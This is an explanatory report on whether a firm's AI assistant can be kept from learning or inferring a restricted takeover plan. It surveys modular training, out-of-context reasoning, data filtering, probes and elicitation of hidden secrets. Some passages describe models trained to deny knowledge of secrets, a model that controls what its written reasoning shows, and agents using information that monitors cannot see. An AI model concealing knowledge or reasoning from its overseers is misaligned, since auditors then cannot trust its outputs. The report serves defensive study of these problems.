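Each setting includes all the pieces of the settings below it, so raising g can only add possible computations. Each training step adjusts the pieces for full privilege and for one lower setting picked at random, so the model still works when most pieces are off. For each request, a monitor gathers signals such as the user's role or the apparent risk, an allocator sets g, and an enforcer applies it.

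These settings control the amount of computation, so they don't correspond to the levels of a clearance ladder, which depend on what the information is about. The training described above does not direct m to the later pieces. Every setting learns from the same text, so the model could store d, the conclusion "we are buying Y", in the first piece. The allocator's goal is also a problem, because it should choose the smallest g that still gives good enough answers, and recalling d may take less computation than answering a harmless question about tax. Rauba and colleagues report that their method can suppress chosen capabilities with limited damage to others, which may help with dangerous skills. To keep secrets with it, the firm would also have to control which knowledge each piece learns, as GRAM does for its modules.

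### From virology to one board memo

GRAM was tested on subjects with about 40 million tokens of text each, while m might have a thousand tokens. Three differences make it risky to assume that the results carry over to m.

A compute ratio averages over a whole subject. Roland and colleagues looked at individual sentences and found that removing a module mostly harmed the model's predictions of a small number of specialised words. A model could therefore do poorly on the firm's deal documents overall and still complete "we are buying" with "Y". To test for d, the firm would have to ask the model about d, in many wordings, before and after fine-tuning.

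The compromise over what the core may learn also matters more when the restricted information is a single document. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, GRAM oversampled most restricted text by a factor of three, and the core learned from half of those batches. If the firm trained on m with these settings, m would appear in about three batches, and there would be a 12.5% chance (0.5³) that the core learned from none of them. One or two updates may leave no usable trace of a memo, but if they did leave one, an average over 40 million tokens wouldn't reveal it.

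The third difference is entanglement. Anthropic warns that some restricted capabilities may be so mixed up with general knowledge that no method, including filtering, can separate them. The firm can easily separate the memo itself, but a level-0 model may still have the bankers' meeting (a), the lawyers' flight (b) and the rule that connects them with a purchase (r) in its core or its prompt. It could then rebuild d without ever having seen m. Removing a module prevents access to m through the weights and, if the core has learned nothing from m, any representation that came from m, but the model could still derive d from a, b and r.

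Modules are also less practical for a fact like d than a library of labelled documents, which is easier to update and inspect. The deal may have begun last week, and the firm would have to retrain the module whenever something changed. Modules and adapters make more sense for expertise that changes slowly and that nobody can look up in one place.

### Reasoning across modules

Suppose the firm keeps the bankers' calendars in one module and the lawyers' travel in another, and managers are cleared to see both. A manager's session loads both modules. GRAM adds the outputs of the active modules and passes the sum to the next layer. That layer and all later ones can combine facts from both modules, so a model that also contains r could infer d, even though neither module contains d.

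The experiments don't show how likely this is, because they measure whether the model gets worse at virology when other modules are on, not whether it can answer a question that needs one fact from virology and another from cybersecurity. GRAM trains with at most one labelled module on, so the model gets little practice in connecting two. It might be worse at such questions than a model that learned everything together. That would help the firm keep d from managers, but it would also make the assistant less useful to the deal team, who need it to connect facts from different departments.

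Modules do allow one new precaution. The firm can bar any session below level 2 from loading the bankers' and lawyers' modules together, and ordinary software can enforce this without analysing their contents. The firm must know in advance that the two are dangerous together, as it must with combinations of documents. The rule also fails if a manager's session loads one module and the manager types the other fact into the prompt.

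## Can a model work out what was withheld from what remains?

Filtering the training data, or leaving a module switched off, can keep the board memo (m) out of a model's weights, but the model may still see clues to it. If the firm fine-tunes its assistant on level-0 documents, the model learns about the bankers' meeting (a) and the lawyers' flight (b) in training. Otherwise, both clues can appear later in its prompt or tool outputs. A monitor might catch an inference from the prompt, because it often shows up in the model's written reasoning, but an inference during training leaves no text to check.

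### Hints scattered through training data

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion through non-trivial reasoning that doesn't appear in the text in front of it. The reasoning may happen during training or in the hidden computation that produces the answer. For example, a model might name, without writing out any steps, the person who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born.

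In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover a fact that its developers had censored from the training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and "City 50337", such as its distance of 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the training text identified it as Paris. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without including any of the distances in the prompt or letting it write out its reasoning.

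They trained ten models in this way, each on five hidden cities. On average the models gave the right name 56% of the time. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so a model couldn't just name a close neighbour. The distances also contained noise, so it couldn't match them to memorised figures. The models could also use what they had worked out. Asked to pick a typical food of the city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, they put 57% probability on the right one.

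The same paper has four other tasks:

| Training text | What the model had to work out | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single coin flips | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but the odds that 22 of 24 models gave were enough to tell a 70% coin from an 80% one |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions | Each function's formula | Could write most of the simple formulas, struggled with more complex ones |
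| Outputs from a mixture of two functions, with no names at all | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models took. Giving GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt, again without written reasoning, worked less well than training it on them. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models probably infer the hidden fact during training, rather than piecing it together from remembered examples when asked.

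Suppose a firm's level-0 documents refer to a deal only as Project Larch and never name the target, Y, but mention that the target makes lifts and that the flight there takes an hour and a half. A model trained on these documents might work out that the target is Y, much as GPT-3.5 worked out that City 50337 was Paris. It would have far less evidence, though. Treutlein and colleagues used about 5,000 examples per city in a purpose-made dataset, whereas a deal might leave a few dozen clues among millions of unrelated sentences. In 2024, they thought the models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

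That judgement is two years old, and GPT-3.5 is several generations behind. The follow-ups from 2025 don't settle how a current model would do on the city task, because they test other kinds of hidden pattern. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes several of them. In one, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it could then state that its code was insecure. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with the city task because in both the model finds a common pattern that the training data only illustrates. In another follow-up, a model that had learned to give 19th-century bird names began to behave more generally as if it came from that century.

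Tests with stricter logic gave weaker results. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, models learned statements about numbers, such as a < b and b < c, only through training and then had to judge whether a < c. They mostly did better than chance but were not consistent.

Some of what a model infers in this way is false. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that a single mechanism, which draws implications by associating concepts, produces both useful generalisations from new facts and false claims. An assistant trained on the firm's calendars could therefore also wrongly infer that the firm plans to buy Z. Such a false rumour can do damage too, and labelling true facts would not prevent it.

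### Combining two facts without writing anything down

Some secrets can be worked out from just two facts. Suppose one level-0 document says that the Larch lawyers visited the target on Tuesday, and another says that Tuesday's visit was to Y. Together they reveal that Y is the target. Researchers call a question that requires linking two facts in this way a two-hop question, and they have tested at length whether models can answer one without writing down the middle step.

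Real-world questions are a poor test, because a model may have seen the answer next to the question's subject. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur together, so a model can get this right without knowing the year. They therefore leave out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

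Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, Hay was born in a city called Showing, and the question is where Russ's spouse was born. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts, with the two facts in each pair in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training also included the combined question and its answer, to teach the models to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs. The models had learned the individual facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

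Two attempts to help Llama 3 8B failed. One stored the first fact of each pair in earlier layers and the second in later ones, so that the model could look them up in order. The other rewarded the model for having the name linking the two facts (the bridge) in its hidden states.

The result depended on how the model got the facts. Llama 3 8B answered some questions correctly without written steps if both facts were in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt among facts about ten unrelated cases. It also sometimes succeeded when it had learned one of the facts before the experiment. For instance, Balesni and colleagues taught it that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on it having already learned who created Scala. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. Since it could recall the second fact only about 65% of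 the time, this is nearly a third of the questions it could have got right.

### Why the middle step gets lost

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model learns the bridge, Hay, in two mismatched forms. Learning whom Russ married teaches it to produce "Hay" as an answer, while learning where Hay was born teaches it to look something up after reading "Hay". If the model writes the name down, it can read it and then look up the birthplace. Otherwise, it has to do the lookup with the form it learned for answering.

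Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found direct evidence that a model can have the knowledge an inference needs and fail to use it. Shi fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models could state the new country almost every time, but they were right about 30% of the time when asked in one go for that country's head of state, or for similar combinations. The original models were right 51–54% of the time on the same chains with the original facts. Shi then replaced only the hidden state at the words for "that person's country" with the state the original model has when it reads the country's name. Accuracy on one form of the questions rose from under 30% to between 35% and 55%, depending on the model, so the models already had the knowledge for the second step.

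Shi turned this into a training method. The model learns by reducing

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep),

where L_LM is the usual error in predicting words and w sets the weight of the other two terms. L_keep penalises changes to the model's hidden states after the same kind of phrase about other people. The new idea is in

L_read = ‖h(description) − h(name)‖² / ‖h(name)‖².

Here h(description) is the hidden state after a phrase like "the country of citizenship of this person", and h(name) is the original model's hidden state after "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Training moves h(description) towards h(name). On Balesni and colleagues' test with fictional people and real things, this raised Llama 3 8B's score from 17% to 49%, out of a possible 67%. The result comes from one single-author preprint, but the preprint reproduces the original failure before repairing it, which makes the comparison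 more convincing.

Two studies that trained small models from scratch suggest that a model's ability to combine facts depends on the combinations it saw in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that their model could combine new pairs of facts only if the second fact had already served as the second step in other combined examples. If the model had seen that fact only by itself, longer training didn't help. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training data included texts that combined two facts. A model with the original GPT-2 design correctly answered up to 76% of new questions about them that required combining two facts. For people whose biographies contained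 only single facts, it answered just 1–2% of such questions, even where it answered 97% of the single-fact questions about them.

This seems to conflict with the 20% that Llama 3 8B scored on people it had just learned about. The results probably differ because the friends who served as bridges in Karmim and colleagues' held-out group were as obscure as everyone else, while Scala appears in many texts that connect it with other things.

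Results with facts in the prompt are mixed as well. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. No model reliably beat a one-in-three guess, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. Balesni and colleagues got some right answers from Llama 3 8B with the facts in the prompt. The tasks and the training differ too much to generalize from either result to other models of that size.

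### Why this failure is not a safeguard

A firm can't rely on spreading clues across separate documents to stop an office assistant from combining them. A model that trains on those documents may never put the clues together, but this failure disappears in the conditions in which an office assistant works.

This limitation affects only answers that a model gives straight away. All four models that Balesni and colleagues tested did much better when they wrote out the steps, and most current assistants do this by default. An employee can also ask the two questions separately and combine the answers.

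Y is also a real company that will have appeared in many contexts in the base model's training data, so a secret about Y resembles the case of Scala more than that of Russ and Hay. A model that has learned in fine-tuning that Larch's target is Y may therefore answer questions about the target without writing Y's name, and a filter that searches for "Y" would miss those answers.

The firm's own paperwork can also combine the facts. Spreading clues across documents stops working once someone writes a weekly summary that mentions both clues and the firm trains on it.

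Developers have good reason to remove this weakness, since a model that can't use what it has learned is worse at ordinary work. Shi's training method is one way to do it, and Zhang and colleagues found another, which passes the model's hidden states through the same layers a second time. With this change, their small model succeeded on every type of test question, including those it had failed before. A firm that relied on the weakness for protection could lose that protection without warning at the next model update.

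Model size probably matters too, although most of these experiments used small models. Balesni and colleagues compared frontier models on real-world questions and found that the gap between answers with and without written steps may be shrinking as models grow. Memorisation could explain some of this change, but informal tests in 2026 suggest the strongest models can chain several remembered facts without writing anything down.

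### Clues in the prompt

An agent that has the clues in its prompt and may reason in writing faces none of these difficulties. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) studied how well language models infer personal attributes from text in the prompt, whereas earlier privacy research had mostly examined whether models repeat personal data from their training. It found that models could infer such data at a scale not previously possible, and that the two usual remedies, anonymising the text and training the model to behave well, did little to stop this. Anonymisation has the same weakness as a codename, because it removes the name and leaves the description.

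They also describe a chatbot that gets people to reveal personal information by asking harmless-looking questions. In the company-Y case, an employee could question the agent in the same way.

Agents can also search for clues. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, models usually revealed the sensitive conclusion that their fragments implied, and in a study that Tallam cites, agents identified people from anonymised interviews. Neither result measures how likely an agent is to find d in a normal week, because the fragments in a test case do imply a conclusion, while most entries in a firm's calendars do not. But both are evidence against the hope that agents will overlook a connection because each piece seems harmless.

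An employee who is allowed to read a and b could work out d without help. But few people read every calendar in the company, while an agent can do it every morning.

### Filtered models that get the material back

A model that has never learned about a subject might be unable to make sense of clues about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some on data with risky biology removed.

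O'Brien and colleagues first searched each document for words on a blocklist. The stricter version of their filter removed any document containing two or more of these words, which took out 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for the final phase. A milder version passed suspicious documents from the final phase to a small language model, which let about half of them back in. The researchers replaced what they removed and saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, and they still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. This is strong evidence that filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights.

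Another test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. The filtered models had never learned the subject, but they could use the abstract to answer the questions.

A method called circuit breaking helped with this by training small adapters that push the model's hidden states for unwanted text away from their usual values, so that the model can't process the text properly. Models with these adapters often failed the questions even when given the abstract. Unlike the filter, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text. No combination of defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

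This is a gap in the defence for someone who wants to keep a dangerous subject away from the public, but it is partly an advantage for a firm with clearance levels. O'Brien and colleagues point out in a footnote that a company running its own model can filter its training data and then open a library on the sensitive subject to trusted users only. The deal team's sessions would get m from the library, and the model could work with m despite never having trained on it.

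### What the firm would have to remove

Suppose the firm wants an assistant for level-0 staff that cannot derive d. It could take away any of the following:

| What the firm removes | How the agent could still reach d | What staff lose |
|---|---|---|
| m | From a and b | Nothing they were entitled to |
| Y's name, replaced by a codename | From descriptions of the target | Very little |
| The rule that such visits point to a purchase (r) | From an employee or document that supplies r | Help with many business questions |
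| Names and places in calendars, but not times | From other clues, such as the hotel bookings (h) | Answers about who is meeting whom, and where |
| All calendars and travel records | From other clues, such as invoices | Help with meetings and travel |

Removing r is meant to block every derivation that relies on it. *Deep Ignorance* shows that developers can filter out a whole subject with tolerable drawbacks if it has its own vocabulary and few links to other subjects. Takeovers are harder to filter out, because a blocklist containing "takeover" and "merger" would remove much of the business press and a good deal of law and economic history. Even a model with no knowledge of takeovers could learn r from one sentence in the prompt, as the filtered models learned biology from an abstract. The employee already knows r, so they could also work out the withheld information themselves if the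 model simply listed a and b.

Less detailed records seem a better compromise. The assistant can still arrange a meeting if it sees that the chief executive is busy from two to four but not with whom, and it can still tell a colleague when to expect a signature if it sees that the lawyers are away until Thursday but not where. The firm keeps most of the convenience, and the assistant can no longer use a and b as clues. The firm has to apply the same rule to every executive and every trip, all year round, or the missing details will be a clue to the deal. It also has to remove detail from the hotel bookings and anything else that reveals the destination.

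To find out what else might reveal d, the deal team could give a strong model all the level-0 records and ask it what the firm is planning. The firm can then close any route to d that the model finds, including routes that no rule covered. Even if the model finds none, a better model, or the same model with one more document, could still work out d.

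## How could anyone tell whether a model is representing restricted information?

A strong model's guesses show what the level-0 records give away. They don't show what the firm's own assistant has done with the board memo (m), the bankers' meeting (a) and the lawyers' flight (b), or whether it has got as far as "we are buying Y" (d). For that, the firm has to test the assistant itself, and each sense of "prevented" needs a different test:

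| To check that the agent doesn't | The firm can | A positive result means | A negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| disclose d | change the secret and compare the answers | the answers depend on the secret | other questions, or a sharper reader |
| access m | search logs, memory and training data for m | m was within the agent's reach | sources that keep no log |
| derive d | supply a and b separately and then together, and look for d | the agent connects these clues | other clues |
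| represent d | look for d in the activations | someone can recover d from them | a form that the method can't read |

The simplest way to check whether a model has derived restricted information is to read its written reasoning. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there, which makes such text weaker evidence of what a model has worked out.

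### Company Y and company Z

Noninterference requires that changing the secret changes nothing an uncleared user can see. To test for it, the firm makes two copies of its assistant. One gets m, and the other gets a decoy memo that names company Z instead of Y but is otherwise identical. Z should be about as well known as Y and in the same business, so that the copies don't differ for some unrelated reason. A tester posing as a level-0 employee then asks both copies the same questions.

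If the memo goes into the prompt, both copies can have the same weights. If it goes into the training data, the firm has to train each copy separately, with the rest of the data in the same order. It should also train several pairs, because two training runs can differ by chance.

Let P_Y(y) and P_Z(y) be the probabilities that the two copies give the answer y to some question. The gap between the copies is

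D = ½ Σ |P_Y(y) − P_Z(y)|,

where the sum runs over all possible answers. D is 0 if the copies answer alike and 1 if they never give the same answer. Nobody can list every answer, so in practice a judge reads one answer and guesses which copy wrote it. The best possible judge is right with probability ½ + D/2. A real judge may be worse, so a judge who beats chance proves that the secret affects the answers, but one who fails doesn't prove that it has no effect. The number of trials matters too. Over 400 guesses, luck alone gives anything from 45% to 55%, so the tester would miss a small leak.

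Like noninterference, the test doesn't catch a deal that the agent infers from a and b. To test for derivation, the firm should leave out both memos and check whether the agent mentions a purchase when it has both a and b but not when it has only one.

Comparing activations is stricter than comparing answers. If the memo never reaches the model, both copies have the same weights and receive the same prompt, so their activations are identical. If the memo is in the prompt, the activations after it will almost certainly differ, if only because the two names are different words. That difference proves that the memo had an influence, but it doesn't prove that the model represents a purchase. To test for that, the tester could add two more copies, one with a memo saying that the firm has hired Y to run the canteen and the other with the same memo about Z. A pattern in the activations that separates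 the purchase memos from the canteen memos for both companies can't come from the names alone.

The comparison of GRAM with filtered models is a similar but weaker test, because it measures only average prediction errors over a whole subject.

### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, ran a test of this kind on outputs. They gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin", told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then saw two stories written with different secrets and chose the one that went with a given word. In another condition, they told the writer to avoid any theme or image associated with the word. Guessing at random would give 50%:

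| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

No story contained its secret word, but most gave it away through setting and imagery. Scores far below 50% also indicate a leak, because a reader who reverses every guess will usually be right. When Opus had to avoid "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. Under the stricter instruction, Sonnet wrote a lighthouse story for 10 or 11 of the 15 secrets, but not when the secret was "lighthouse".

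Short jokes leaked nothing. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and an answer that doesn't depend on the secret satisfies noninterference. Leakage from essays with a fixed five-paragraph structure also stayed near chance for every model except Llama 4. An agent that has read m might therefore be safe when it gives the canteen's hours and unsafe when it writes the staff newsletter. This is an extrapolation, since Holtzman and West tested single words and mostly creative writing, though they expect more constrained tasks to leak less.

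Their results also show that clean output is poor evidence that a model lacks access to a secret. Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters all had the secret word in their prompts. Stories by the two smaller models showed no detectable leakage, but for the largest model, the reader picked the right story 84% of the time.

### Traces of training

If the restricted information was trained into the weights, the tester can compare the trained model with the model it started from. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this with 33 fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words. For a model trained on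 false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary". When they added the difference back to the activations while the model wrote, the model produced text like its fine-tuning data.

An AI agent given these results was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models. But mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. A firm that trains an adapter only on deal documents should therefore expect an auditor to find their subject in the activations. If the firm mixes m with a year of routine paperwork, the auditor may find nothing even though the model has learned m.

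Subtracting the Z copy from the Y copy would be more specific than subtracting the base model, because it would cancel the effects that any takeover memo would have. A suitable set of models already exists. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes twenty copies of one model, each fine-tuned to keep a different word secret but otherwise to chat normally.

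### What a probe can find

A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to read a property off a model's activations. In its usual form it computes

ŷ = g(Wh + c),

where h is the list of activations at one layer, W and c are numbers learned from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a probability. For company Y, the tester would collect activations from sessions with each memo, train the probe to tell them apart, and try it on new questions. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about which memo the model read.

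A model may represent that information without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. An unused trace of d is harmless if the firm promised only that employees would never learn d, but it breaks a promise that the agent cannot represent d.

A probe may also make the inference itself. Suppose one number in the activations is 1 if the bankers met the chief executive and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 if the lawyers flew to Y's city and 0 otherwise. A probe that adds the two and reports a deal whenever the sum is above 1.5 will be right every time, even if the model never combined the two facts. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a related problem, in which a probe memorises its training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang give the probe a control task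 that it can solve only by memorising. If the probe does well on the control task, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what the model represents.

The firm could adapt this idea by training a second probe to detect a meaningless combination of facts, such as "the bankers met the chief executive and the canteen served fish". If that probe works as well as the one for d, the tester has learned only that the model holds the separate facts.

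A probe's failure to find the information is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to detect it. A tester can train a probe only for a secret they already know, so this work has to go to someone with clearance 2.

### Changing the activations

Researchers test whether a model uses something that a probe has found by changing that part of the activations and checking how the output changes. In the copy that has read m, a tester could replace the pattern for Y with the pattern for Z and ask the model where the target has its head office. If the answer changes from Y's city to Z's, the model was using the pattern.

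These interventions can go wrong in two ways, which *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls incompleteness and lack of selectivity. An intervention is incomplete if the model can still recover the information researchers tried to remove, and unselective if it also damages something else that affects the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. Probes detected a property almost perfectly at every layer of two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Changing the activations along a single direction had the expected effect in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL, neither that nor removing a larger set of directions had a selective effect, apparently because the information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

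### Getting a model to give up its secret

Testers can also try to make the model reveal the information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying knowledge of it. They then tried various methods of drawing out the secret and asked a smaller model to guess it from the results. The most effective method was prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it.

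| Model | Secret | How the model uses it | Auditor's success with prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | a word, such as "gold" | gives hints about it | low |
| Secret Side Constraint | an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | follows it | over 90%, with five guesses |
| User Gender | whether the user is male or female | fits its advice to it | over 90%, where chance is 50% |

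A variant in which the model writes the user's next message did about as well, perhaps because the secrecy training applied mainly to the assistant's side of the conversation. On Taboo, nearly every method failed when the auditor asked for the word directly. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and success improved notably when the researchers combined prefilling with asking for the word in another language. Neither the Taboo word nor the user's gender appeared in the training text, so the models had inferred both, much as GPT-3.5 inferred that City 50337 was Paris.

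These are all black-box methods, which only send text to the model and read its replies. Cywiński and colleagues also tried two white-box methods, which read the model's activations. The logit lens converts the activations of a middle layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features that people can interpret. Both methods usually helped the auditor on everyday prompts. The same readings from a model without the secret didn't help, apart from a slight signal in the encoded-instruction case, so the clues came from what the tested model had learned.

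The white-box methods worked less well on direct questions, because a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret. So a tester for company Y shouldn't look for d only while the agent is declining to discuss it, and would do better to look while the agent is working on tasks where d would be useful.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. This reader outperformed the earlier white-box methods on all three kinds of secret-keeping model. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on such activations can leave a reader like this unable to detect the concept it is supposed to reveal. A reader's failure to find restricted information is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, unless the tester has checked that the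 reader can find that information in a model known to have it.

Successful elicitation is stronger evidence but still needs a comparison. If a tester writes "The company we are buying is" and lets the model continue, a model that was never trained on m may still name Y because Y is an obvious target. If the copy trained on m names Y and the copy trained on the decoy names Z, guessing is no longer a plausible explanation. If neither copy names a company, a better prompt may still elicit the secret, as it did for Taboo.

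### A shared workspace

The methods so far look for a secret that the tester already suspects. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to list the concepts a model has in mind without naming them first. They call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it uses the average

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

which measures how a small change in that layer's activations affects the last layer, at the same word and all later ones, over a thousand texts. Combining J_ℓ with the step that turns the last layer into words gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction. Activations that point strongly in a word's direction make the model more likely to say that word at some point, though it may never do so.

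Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, they gave it the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

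They also swapped "France" for "China", and this single change altered the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Swaps across a wider range of subjects were less reliable, working in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the swap was stronger. They conclude that the model keeps a small shared store of concepts that many later processes can read, and compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain. The store typically has about 25 word directions active at once and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

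To check whether this small part drives the model's answer, they split the pattern for an unspoken middle step into the part inside the workspace and the rest. Swapping the workspace part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the rest changed it in 28%. When they held the workspace fixed, swapping the rest changed the answer in only 6% of trials, so most of its effect had also passed through the workspace.

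Instructions gave only partial control over what entered the workspace. When a model was told to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the workspace more often than when it wasn't mentioned. "Don't think about" worked even less well than "ignore". The instruction "never think about buying Y" may therefore cause a level-0 agent to represent d.

Gurnee and colleagues don't discuss clearance levels, so applying their work to compartments is an inference. If a model broadcasts its working concepts to many processes, nothing in that arrangement restricts a concept to one purpose. Once a deal-team document has put d in the workspace, the part of the model that drafts a reply to an employee can use it too. This is a reason not to put several clearance levels into one session and rely on the model to keep them apart. The argument doesn't apply to separate sessions,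 which don't share activations. It also doesn't prove that compartments inside a model are impossible, since nobody trained these models to have any, and a model with separate modules might organise its concepts differently.

A readable workspace might also help a guard, who could watch for "acquisition" while the agent goes through the calendars. But models do a lot of work outside the workspace. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the workspace until someone asked for the line's length. The lens also gives directions only for single-token concepts, and many company names are longer than one token. An agent could therefore take the deal into account in a routine task, such as ordering news items, while the guard's screen showed nothing about it.
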